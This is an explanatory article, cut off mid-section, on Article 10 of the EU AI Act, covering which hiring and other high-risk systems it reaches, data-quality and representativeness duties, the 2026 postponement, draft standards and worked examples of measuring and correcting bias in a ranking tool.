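# Article 10 of the EU AI Act: data quality, bias and sensitive data in high-risk AI

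## What does Article 10 require, of whom and from when?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, imposes few or no duties on most AI systems, and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 10 requires whoever develops a high-risk system to build and test it on data sets of adequate quality, manage those data sets properly, and examine them for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

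Article 10 does not yet apply. In July 2026, days before the first high-risk rules were due to start, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also replaced Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to counter bias, with a wider permission in a new Article 4a.

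### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act gives two routes to high-risk status. One is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product must undergo a third-party assessment before sale. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device can qualify this way. Of these products, Article 10 applies directly only to those in Section A of Annex I. For those in Section B, sectoral law has to adopt equivalent requirements. Section B has always included cars and aircraft, and the European Parliament and Council moved machinery there in 2026.

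The other route to high-risk classification depends on the system's purpose. Annex III lists the uses that count in eight areas, among them education, law enforcement, migration and employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

A tool that ranks job applicants is one of the clearest high-risk cases in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe one that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and gives recruiters a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can override it, but the Commission still classes it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The Commission adds that human involvement never changes the area or purpose for which a provider intends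 a system. It is enough for an evaluation to appreciably influence who gets the job, even if it doesn't settle the choice.

Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are exempt. Under Article 6(3), the provider must show that the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission would exempt a program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications. If the program chose the qualifications itself, or scored CVs against the description it had written, it would be high-risk. Splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules would not exempt it, because the Commission would assess the modules together.

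The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which in EU data protection law means automated evaluation of personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. It is hard to see how software could rank applicants from their CVs without profiling them. The guidelines are still a draft and have missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 set by Article 6(5), but the text of the Act leaves the Commission little room to change its position on ranking tools.

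### Who has to comply

The duties in Article 10 fall on providers, because Article 16 makes them responsible for their systems' compliance. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces both definitions.

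A software company that sells a ranking tool is its provider, and an employer that buys the tool is a deployer. An employer that builds a tool for its own hiring is both. A provider established outside the EU comes under the Act if it sells its system in the EU or if someone uses the system's output there.

An employer can also become a provider without building anything. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a purpose that makes it high-risk. A firm that uses a general chatbot to score job applications may then be responsible for training data it has never seen. The original provider must supply technical documentation, known failure modes and targeted technical access, unless it clearly specified in advance that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. That list does not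 expressly include access to the training data.

Deployers that do not become providers have a much smaller data duty. Article 26(4) requires them to ensure that the input data they control, such as the applications they feed into a ranking tool, are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

### The three kinds of data set

Article 10 concerns training, validation and testing data, which the Act defines by their function. Developers use training data to fit a system's learnable parameters, the numbers inside a model that change as it learns. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that learning does not change, partly to prevent underfitting (a model too crude to catch the pattern) and overfitting (a model that has in effect memorised its examples). A validation set may be separate or part of the training set. Before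 the system reaches the market, an independent evaluation using testing data must confirm that it performs as expected.

The developer of a tool that ranks applications could use past applications and their outcomes for training, validation and testing. The developer would have to keep some of them out of training and tuning, or the final test would not be independent.

### Article 10, paragraph by paragraph

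Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers that train models with data must develop their systems on training, validation and testing sets that meet the criteria in paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 and in Article 4a(1), which has contained the conditions for using sensitive data since July 2026.

Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices appropriate for the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* lists eight matters that these practices must concern in particular:

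- (a) The relevant design choices. For a ranking tool these would include what it predicts and which parts of an application it takes into account.
- (b) How the provider collected the data and where they come from, with the original purpose of collection if they are personal data. People who applied for a job five years ago did not send in their CVs to train software.
- (c) Data preparation, such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation. Deciding which past applicants get the label "good hire" belongs here.
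- (d) Assumptions, above all about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. If a manager's old ratings stand in for ability, the provider has to formulate that assumption.
- (e) An assessment of whether the necessary data sets are available, large enough and suitable.
- (f) An examination for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.
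- (g) Appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.
- (h) Gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and ways to address them.

Much of this requires the provider to consider issues and make decisions without prescribing the outcome. Paragraph 3 sets the standard for the data themselves. The provider must use data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The data sets must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system. A provider may meet these criteria with a combination of data sets when no single one is enough. In its non-binding summary above the article, the European Commission omits "to the best extent possible" and refers simply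 to data that are "free of errors", which is stricter than the law.

Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is to be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A provider that trained a tool on applications from American software engineers would have to explain why that data was suitable if it sold the tool for hiring nurses in Portugal.

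Paragraph 5 is now empty. Paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to the testing data of systems built without training a model, such as an expert system that draws conclusions from rules written by specialists. Those rules may well be biased, but they are not a data set, so the provider has to catch the bias in testing or through the risk management that Article 9 requires.

### Proof, inspection and fines

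A provider must meet the requirements by the time it places the system on the market or puts it into service. Before then it must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and it must keep it for ten years afterwards. Annex IV prescribes the contents, which include the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data sets, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how it labelled and cleaned them. Article 17 also requires a quality management system with written procedures for handling data, from acquisition to retention. Small and medium-sized enterprises may provide the technical documentation in a simplified form, and since the 2026 amendments so may "small mid-caps". *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million.

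The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that it meets the requirements. The provider of a recruitment tool carries out this assessment itself, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, as the European Parliament and Council note in recital 43. Annex I systems go through the assessment that their product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added. Outsiders will therefore normally first see a hiring tool's data only after the tool is on sale, if at all.

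Article 74(12) entitles market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, to full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data sets, to the extent their tasks require it. Under Article 77, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain information and documentation through the market surveillance authorities. If the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose AI model and a hiring tool that runs on it, the European Commission's AI Office, not the national authority, supervises the tool's provider.

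Article 99(4) sets the maximum fine for breaching the provider's duties, including those under Article 10, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this treatment to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

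### The dates, and why they moved

Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delays are sixteen and twelve months respectively.

Many systems will stay outside the Act for longer than that. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that this rule applies to a system's type and model. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may therefore keep selling identical ones without new obligations or certification.

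Recital 177 of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition is hard to apply to older systems, which never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act. It seems unclear whether retraining a system each year on new applications would end the exemption.

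The postponement also widened the exemption, because the cut-off moved with the starting date. On the old timetable, a ranking tool that first went on sale in October 2026 would have had to comply with Article 10 from its first day. Now it can stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change. The exemption has no end date for private employers' tools, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, which Annex X lists.

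The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The first was that the technical standards for putting the requirements into practice were late. The Commission had requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025; most of the standards are still in preparation. The second was that many Member States were late in designating their national authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. A year after that deadline, FPF found that few countries had notified the Commission of a point of contact. It named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus three more whose notifications awaited a final national decision. In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council concluded that the added compliance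 costs of keeping the old date would have outweighed the benefits.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". It argues that Brussels only gained time, when the real problem with the Act is overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. "Cosmetic" is a fair description of the changes to Article 10, since paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 are unchanged and the amendments to paragraphs 1 and 6 only redirect a cross-reference. FPF, in a more neutral tone, also observes that the amendments left the Act's core obligations alone.

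It is weaker as an argument against the delay. No provider had yet had to comply with Article 10 in 2026, so no enforcement experience showed that the article's wording was at fault, whereas the standards and many of the supervisors were clearly missing. More time is a sensible remedy if both are in place before December 2027. The amended Act has no mechanism for moving the new dates again if the standards are not ready.

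## How good must the data be?

Article 10(3) requires data to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's 2021 proposal made both requirements absolute, and the way legislators softened them helps clarify what the final text means.

### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The Commission proposed that data sets "shall be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Recital 44 of the proposal was milder, since it referred to "sufficiently relevant" data and to the system's intended purpose, but the article had no such qualification. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each softened the article differently, and the final text combines their changes.

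| Version | Representativeness | Errors and completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "representative" | "free of errors and complete" |
| Council, December 2022 | "representative" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" and "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose" |
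| Final Act, 2024 | "sufficiently representative" | the Council's wording, plus "in view of the intended purpose" |

Critics had objected that no real data set could meet the 2021 version. Fiazza, writing about medical robots, complained that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill", because a complete data set would have to cover rare events, unusual anatomies and rare diseases. Ebers and colleagues thought the rule was impossible to enforce and feared that it would hamper innovation. Liza's 2022 workshop paper, *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports both objections and adds a technical one. No theory can predict how many examples a deep learning model needs before it works reliably on new cases, so developers rely on rules of thumb, such as a multiple of the number of input features. Liza argues that nobody can tell whether a data set is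 complete without knowing the right quantity. "Error" is also hard to define when a model learns from unlabelled text or images.

The objection to "free of errors" was sound, because even a few thousand CVs are bound to contain some errors. The argument about quantity is weaker. It works against the "prior assessment" of quantity in the Commission's draft, but the final text requires only "an assessment", so a provider can train a system, test it on held-back examples, and find out whether it had enough data.

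### What the final wording demands

"To the best extent possible" could set a duty of effort, which a provider fulfils by trying hard enough, or a duty of result, which it fulfils only if the data are good enough. The drafting history gives some support to a duty of effort, since legislators added the phrase after critics told them that the result was unattainable. The Act's origins, however, suggest a duty of result. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on EU product safety law, a field in which manufacturers are generally responsible for the state of the product, however careful they were. Legislators also didn't adopt Parliament's wording, "appropriately vetted for errors", which would have set a pure duty of effort.

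The most convincing reading is that paragraph 3 imposes a duty of result, limited to what is possible. If the company behind a ranking tool has wrong employment dates in its records and could correct them from the original CVs, it would breach paragraph 3 by leaving them wrong, even if it had followed a careful checking procedure. But if some applicants had exaggerated their experience years ago in ways that no one can now verify, those errors would not put the company in breach.

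It is less clear whether cost can excuse a provider from improving its data. "Possible" is a stricter word than "reasonable", and paragraph 3 makes no allowance for expense. However, Article 8 says that compliance with all the high-risk requirements must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a provider could argue that it need not attempt what no competent developer does. No court has ruled on this because Article 10 doesn't apply yet.

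The phrase "to the best extent possible" probably doesn't also soften "relevant" and "sufficiently representative". It comes after them, and "sufficiently" would be redundant if the phrase covered them. The accompanying recital, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 67*, supports this reading. It refers to the requirement for data to be "to the best extent possible complete and free of errors" and leaves out relevance and representativeness. This matters to providers because hardly any data exist for some small groups. On this reading, a provider whose data are not representative enough for the intended purpose can't plead that better data were unavailable, and has to find better data or narrow the purpose.

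The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" allows that second way out. A data set is complete or incomplete only in relation to a task, and the provider defines the task. A company with good data on nurses in Portugal can sell a tool for hiring nurses in Portugal. If it advertises the same tool for every occupation in the EU, its data must meet a higher standard. A company can restrict its tool to certain jobs or countries, but it could hardly sell one that is unfit for applicants from an ethnic minority, because employers can't turn those applicants away.

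Under Recital 67, the criteria also apply to labels, so a wrongly assigned "good hire" label is an error in the data. The recital adds that the completeness requirement should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques, so a company doesn't fall short of it by removing names and addresses before training.

### Representative of whom, and in what numbers?

The relevant population is the people on whom deployers will use the system. For a hiring tool, these are the likely applicants, who may differ considerably from the country's residents. The Act requires the data to have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups concerned but doesn't define the term. It should at least mean that the data include enough people from each group for the provider to tell how the system treats that group.

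Take a company that tests its ranking tool on 1,000 applicants from a country's ethnic majority and 200 from a minority. Recruiters have judged every application by hand, and in each group the tool disagrees with them about 10% of the time. Since these people are only a sample, the true error rates may be different. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the error rate and n the number of people. It comes to about 1.9 percentage points for the majority and 4.2 for the minority. The minority's true error rate could plausibly be anything from 6% to 14%.

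The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is wider still, about 4.6 points. If the tool's error rate were four points higher for minority applicants, a test of this size would fail to detect the difference more often than not.

To reduce the minority's margin to 2 points, the company would need about 864 minority applicants, more than four times as many as it has. Halving the margin takes four times as many people because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Article 10 prescribes no margin, but a company that calls 200 people "sufficient" should be able to state the smallest difference it needs to detect and show that 200 people are enough.

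Adding 664 minority applicants would also raise the minority's share of the test set from 16.7% to 46%. If "representative" meant matching the proportions of the applicant pool, this would make the test set less representative even though it would improve the test. That can't be right for a provision that expressly mentions groups. Paragraph 3 avoids this problem by letting data sets meet the criteria in combination. The company can keep its 1,200 applicants as a sample of the whole pool and add a separate sample of minority applicants to measure errors in that group.

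Read literally, the same rule would let a rich training set make up for a poor testing set. That would defeat the purpose of an independent test, so a cautious provider would keep training and testing data separate when combining data sets.

Making a data set more complete can also make it less representative. Suppose 30 of the majority's records and 40 of the minority's have gaps, perhaps because the form had no place for foreign qualifications. The quickest way to get a complete data set is to delete all 70, but the majority then loses 3% of its records and the minority 20%. That leaves 970 and 160 people, and the minority's share falls from 16.7% to 14.2%. The minority's margin of error grows to about 4.6 points, and the company has removed the people whose applications the tool is most likely to misread.

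If "to the best extent possible" qualifies completeness but not representativeness, the company should keep the incomplete records. It could ask the applicants for the missing details, or mark them as missing and check how well the tool works with gaps, since real applications will have them too.

### Data that match the setting

Under Article 42(1), a high-risk system is presumed to comply with paragraph 4, on the setting in which deployers will use it, if its provider has trained and tested it on data reflecting the specific geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use. The European Parliament and Council did not change this rule in 2026 and only added a paragraph on cybersecurity to Article 42.

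The presumption looks almost circular, because a provider gets it by doing roughly what paragraph 4 requires anyway. Its use is procedural, in that once a company has shown that its data come from applications for nursing jobs in Portugal, the authority has to explain why they still don't fit the setting. The presumption doesn't help the company under paragraph 3, because Portuguese data can still be full of errors or contain too few applicants from a minority.

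The presumption also applies only if the system was both trained and tested on such data. A company that trains on American applications and tests on Portuguese ones does not get the presumption, though it may still persuade an authority that it complies. Tools built on large language models are normally in this position.

### Building on someone else's model

Many developers of hiring tools no longer train their own models and instead build on a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked on such a system with a bank's compliance and software teams. The system uses third-party models, without further training, to extract information from CVs and job descriptions, convert it into numerical form and score the match. Human recruiters make the final decision. The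 paper treats this design as a stress test for compliance because the provider of the hiring system must meet the requirements, but the model's maker often holds the evidence needed to show compliance. Open models solve only part of the problem, because being able to download a model doesn't make its workings understandable.

It is uncertain whether Article 10 covers the model's original training data. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and in such a tool the model's maker fitted practically all of them. On that definition, the web pages and books behind the model are training data of a high-risk system, and the hiring company is responsible for them. The contrary argument relies on the end of paragraph 1, which applies the criteria "whenever such data sets are used". On this reading, a company that only writes instructions for a finished model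 uses no training set, so only its testing data would have to meet the criteria. Paragraph 6 sets that rule for systems built without training a model, but a language model hardly fits that description.

The wording favours the wider reading, but hardly anyone could strictly comply with it. A hiring company can't show that a large part of the internet is representative of Portuguese nurses, and it usually can't inspect the data. If it trains the model further on good local applications, it can at least argue that the two bodies of data meet the criteria in combination. Otherwise it has to rely mostly on its testing data, which it chooses itself and which can reveal poor performance for a group whatever the cause.

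The amended Article 25(4) entitles the provider of a high-risk system to some help from its suppliers. The provider and each supplier must set out in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2024 version listed systems, tools, services, components and processes. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added "AI model", which makes clear that model makers are included. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a small developer can get a written agreement from a firm that only posts its model for download.

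Article 25(4) doesn't mention training data, and it leaves the parties to negotiate what is "necessary". A start-up that buys access on standard terms has little bargaining power. It may get more from Article 53, which requires makers of general-purpose models to give those who build on them documentation that covers, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the maker curated them. This documentation only describes the data, so no one can use it to count errors or minority applicants. Recital 67 also permits providers to rely on third parties that offer certified compliance services, including checks on the integrity of data sets. With the maker's permission, an auditor could in principle inspect a model's data in confidence and vouch for them to hundreds of hiring companies.

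### The draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn words like "sufficiently" into criteria a developer can check. CEN and CENELEC are drafting two for Article 10, and both will be voluntary. But once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each standard against the Act before citing it.

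The draft standard on data-set quality, prEN 18284, contains requirements and guidance for creating and managing data sets, along with metrics for their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Slides by the working group's convenor, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), include an outline of the draft from June 2025. Raw data and annotations have separate chapters, each with a part on "poisoned" material, which someone has tampered with to corrupt a model. Other chapters cover the stages of a data set's life from planning to retirement. Under one of these, testing data should have "semantic independence", presumably so that a reworded copy of a CV from the training data isn't used as a new test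 case.

The companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias from design choices in the algorithm. The 2025 outline has chapters on assessing bias, reducing it in raw data and annotations, and limiting the impact of any that remains. Davenport was still asking for help with the section on how to measure bias. The draft addresses only bias that the provider and deployer did not intend, judged by their own specifications for the system. If a company deliberately sets its tool to give people lower scores for career breaks, the effect on women may fall outside the standard and still be unlawful.

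Neither standard is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the AI Act standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In February 2026, ETUC reported a plan to send both data drafts to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, still listed both as under development. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, now lists a draft edition of the bias standard dated November 2026. DIN's page for the data-set standard showed no draft edition in August, and there has been no sign of one since.

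The public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, and the standard was out by July. At that pace, the bias standard could appear in the second half of 2027, leaving the Commission at most a few months to review it before the rules start to apply to hiring tools. The data-set standard, which matters more for paragraph 3, will probably come later.

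Hiring companies can manage without harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications", since they assess their own systems and may prove compliance in other ways. Some manufacturers need them to avoid an outside assessment. Even where product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards, Article 43(3) allows this for a high-risk AI system only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the high-risk requirements, including those on data.

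In the meantime, developers can turn to older documents, such as the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, a 2024 European technical report on data governance (TR 18115) and a 2024 specification on treating unwanted bias (TS 12791). None of them gives a presumption of compliance with the Act. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, points out that the two 2024 documents are recommendations, not standards.

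The Commission could also fill the gap with guidelines, since Article 96 of the 2024 Act requires it to write some on Articles 8 to 15. None on Article 10 appears to have come out by early December 2026. In recital 37 of the 2026 amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council ask for guidelines by 1 August 2027. Those are meant to explain how makers of Annex I products can fit the Act into their existing procedures, so they won't settle how many applicants a dataset needs.

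## Which biases must a provider look for, and how?

Points (f) and (g) of Article 10(2) require providers to look for biases in their data and counter them. The Act does not define "bias", but the duty covers only biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

### What counts as a bias

Without a definition, "bias" can cover very different faults. The examples in van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) include a calculation error that distorted election results in Saxony, training data with more men than women, and a dating app with a seemingly neutral system but few users of some ethnicities. All of these could be biases under the current wording, so the three harms are a better guide than the word itself to what a provider has to look for.

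Harm to health and safety matters most for products such as medical devices. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, gives the example of a system that diagnoses cardiovascular disease. Gestational diabetes and long-term smoking are important predictors of the disease in women, so the system may work less well for them if the developer leaves these factors out of the data.

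Fundamental rights cover more than the EU's equality directives do. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, ethnic origin, social origin, property or birth. "Such as" normally introduces examples, although *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) treats the list as exhaustive. Lawyers disagree about how far the Charter binds private companies, but point (f) applies to private providers regardless. A company whose ranking tool gives lower scores to applicants from poor families should therefore examine that bias, even though no equality directive protects social origin.

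### Direct and indirect discrimination

The equality directives protect six characteristics: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. An employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of one of these. As Meding points out, this requires no intent. Direct discrimination by algorithms almost always happens because a criterion is itself a protected characteristic, according to *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods. A provider can prevent this by leaving that criterion out.

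Indirect discrimination is harder to find. It occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. "Necessary" means that the rule's benefit is in proportion to its harm and that no less harmful means would achieve the aim. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice found that a Spanish pension rule on part-time work discriminated against women, who made up more than 80% of part-time workers.

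Bias in the statistical sense is a measurable difference between groups, and it may be lawful. A tool for hiring nurses in Portugal that requires fluent Portuguese will select fewer recent migrants, but a hospital can probably justify the requirement. Conversely, an employer that rejects an applicant because of her religion discriminates against her even if its overall figures are balanced. Averages can also hide a problem that affects only people with a combination of characteristics. For instance, a tool may treat women and older people well on average but reject older women. Meding considers it an open question whether the Court of Justice recognises this as a separate form of discrimination.

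### Data sets or outputs?

Meding argues that point (f) covers only the data that go into a system. The Act's rule on biased outputs, in Article 15(4), applies only to systems that continue to learn after they are on the market. On this reading, only general equality law covers the outputs of an ordinary ranking tool, which doesn't change once it is on sale. Van Bekkum draws a similar line, excluding biases encoded in the model or caused by using a system in a context it wasn't designed for.

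Although the wording of Article 10(2) supports limiting the examination to data sets, point (f) requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination. It is hard to see how a provider could judge that likelihood without checking whom the trained system selects, since a data set can harm applicants only when a system uses it. Other provisions also suggest that the provider should check the system. Article 9 requires it to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and Annex IV requires it to document the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts".

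A provider that tests only its data would therefore take a considerable risk. The narrow reading matters more for correcting bias than for testing for it. If the data are sound and the bias comes from the model's design, the duty to reduce it comes from Article 9, not point (g), even though the draft European standard on bias covers both causes.

Feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs, can fall under both Article 10 and Article 15. Suppose a ranking tool learns from the careers of the people its customers hire. Applicants with low scores don't get the job, so they can never prove the score wrong, and the next training set contains even fewer successful employees like them. If the tool keeps learning while in use, Article 15(4) requires the provider to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. If the provider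 sells a fixed tool and trains a new version each year, that rule probably doesn't apply, but Article 10(2)(f) does, because it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence future inputs.

### Measuring bias in a ranking tool

Suppose instead that the company with 1,000 majority and 200 minority applicants in its test set gets worse results. Recruiters have judged 40% of each group to be qualified. In this example, the company knows each applicant's ethnic origin, though in practice it may not be allowed to record it.

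| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Selected | 300 (30%) | 36 (18%) |
| Qualified applicants selected | 280 of 400 (70%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 4 of 120 (3.3%) |
| Correct decisions | 860 (86%) | 148 (74%) |

Across all 1,200 applicants the tool is right 84% of the time. A company that reported only this figure would miss the problem entirely.

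Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, compares the selection rates. Here the ratio is 18/30, or 0.6. Auditors often compare it with the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. EU law has no such threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises fixed thresholds because they raise false alarms in small groups and overlook real differences in large ones.

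A low ratio does not reveal its cause. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, its selection rate is

q × (share of the qualified selected) + (1 − q) × (share of the unqualified selected).

For the minority this gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.033 = 0.18. But the result would also be 0.18 if only 22% of minority applicants were qualified and the tool selected 70% of those, the same share as in the majority. The ratio would still be 0.6, even though the tool's error rates for qualified and unqualified applicants would be the same in both groups.

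Equal opportunity avoids this ambiguity by comparing only qualified applicants. The tool selected 70% of them in the majority and 40% in the minority, a gap far too wide to be chance, even with only 80 qualified people in the minority. At the majority's rate, it would have selected 56 of those 80 instead of 32, so 24 qualified people lost their chance of an interview. Equalised odds, a stricter measure, also compares unqualified applicants. The tool selected 3.3% of them in both groups, but the minority's figure depends on just four people.

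All these error rates assume that the recruiters' judgement is correct. If the recruiters underrated minority applicants, more than 80 were really qualified and the tool's record may be worse than it looks. Statistical parity doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of who is qualified, which is its main advantage.

A provider can't always satisfy every fairness measure at once. When the groups differ in how many people are qualified, a tool that identifies qualified applicants better than chance cannot have both equal selection rates (statistical parity) and equal error rates. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", which means picking whichever measure makes a system look fair. The company could reach perfect statistical parity by selecting 24 more minority applicants at random from those it had rejected, but most of them would be unqualified. It should choose its measure before it sees the results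 and explain why the measure suits the job.

These figures don't settle whether the tool discriminates unlawfully, and Weerts stresses that metrics can never replace a court's assessment of the context. The ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant show that the minority is at a particular disadvantage, but the employer could still try to justify it. The equal-opportunity figures would make that difficult, because a tool that rejects 60% of qualified minority applicants is a poor way to find qualified people, and recruiters evidently identified those applicants by reading the applications by hand. The employer would have to argue that reading by hand is too slow or expensive, and a court would decide whether that justifies the disadvantage.

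### Finding the cause and correcting it

The company should check at least four possible causes in its data:

- Too few minority applicants in the training set, so that the tool has little to learn from.
- Labels that repeat old prejudice, for example if managers gave good minority employees poor ratings.
- Missing or uninformative attributes, such as a form that doesn't record foreign qualifications properly.
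- Proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin.

The tool selects unqualified people equally often in both groups, which suggests that it is worse at telling qualified minority applicants from unqualified ones. If it deducted points from every minority applicant, it would normally select fewer of the unqualified ones too. Sparse data or missing attributes would therefore explain the errors better than a uniform penalty, though four people are not much evidence.

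Relabelling corrects wrong outcomes in the training data. The company could ask several assessors to judge old applications again without seeing names or previous ratings. This helps if the original labels reflect prejudice, but it doesn't fix a shortage of examples.

Reweighting gives some records more influence during training. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* describes it among "pre-processing" methods, which change the data before they reach the model. If a training set has five majority applicants for every minority applicant, counting each minority record five times gives the two groups equal influence. But this adds no information about minority applicants, and it multiplies the influence of any wrong label in their records by five.

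Collecting new data is slower and more expensive, but it is the only one of the three methods that supplies missing information. The company could get more applications from the minority or add a question about foreign diplomas. Whichever method it chooses, it should repeat the test on applicants whose data it did not use to make the correction.

Developers can also build a fairness constraint into training or adjust the model's scores afterwards. A lower pass mark for minority applicants would quickly close the gap, but it treats people differently because of their ethnic origin, which is direct discrimination unless an exception for positive action applies. Weerts explains that Dutch law allows such preferential treatment only to reduce actual disadvantages and only in reasonable proportion to that aim.

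### Proxies and the Dutch student-grant audit

Deleting the ethnicity column from a data set prevents a system from using ethnicity directly, but other columns may carry much of the same information. The best-documented example is DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance. In 2023 the education minister told the lower house of parliament that DUO held no data directly showing students' migration background (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

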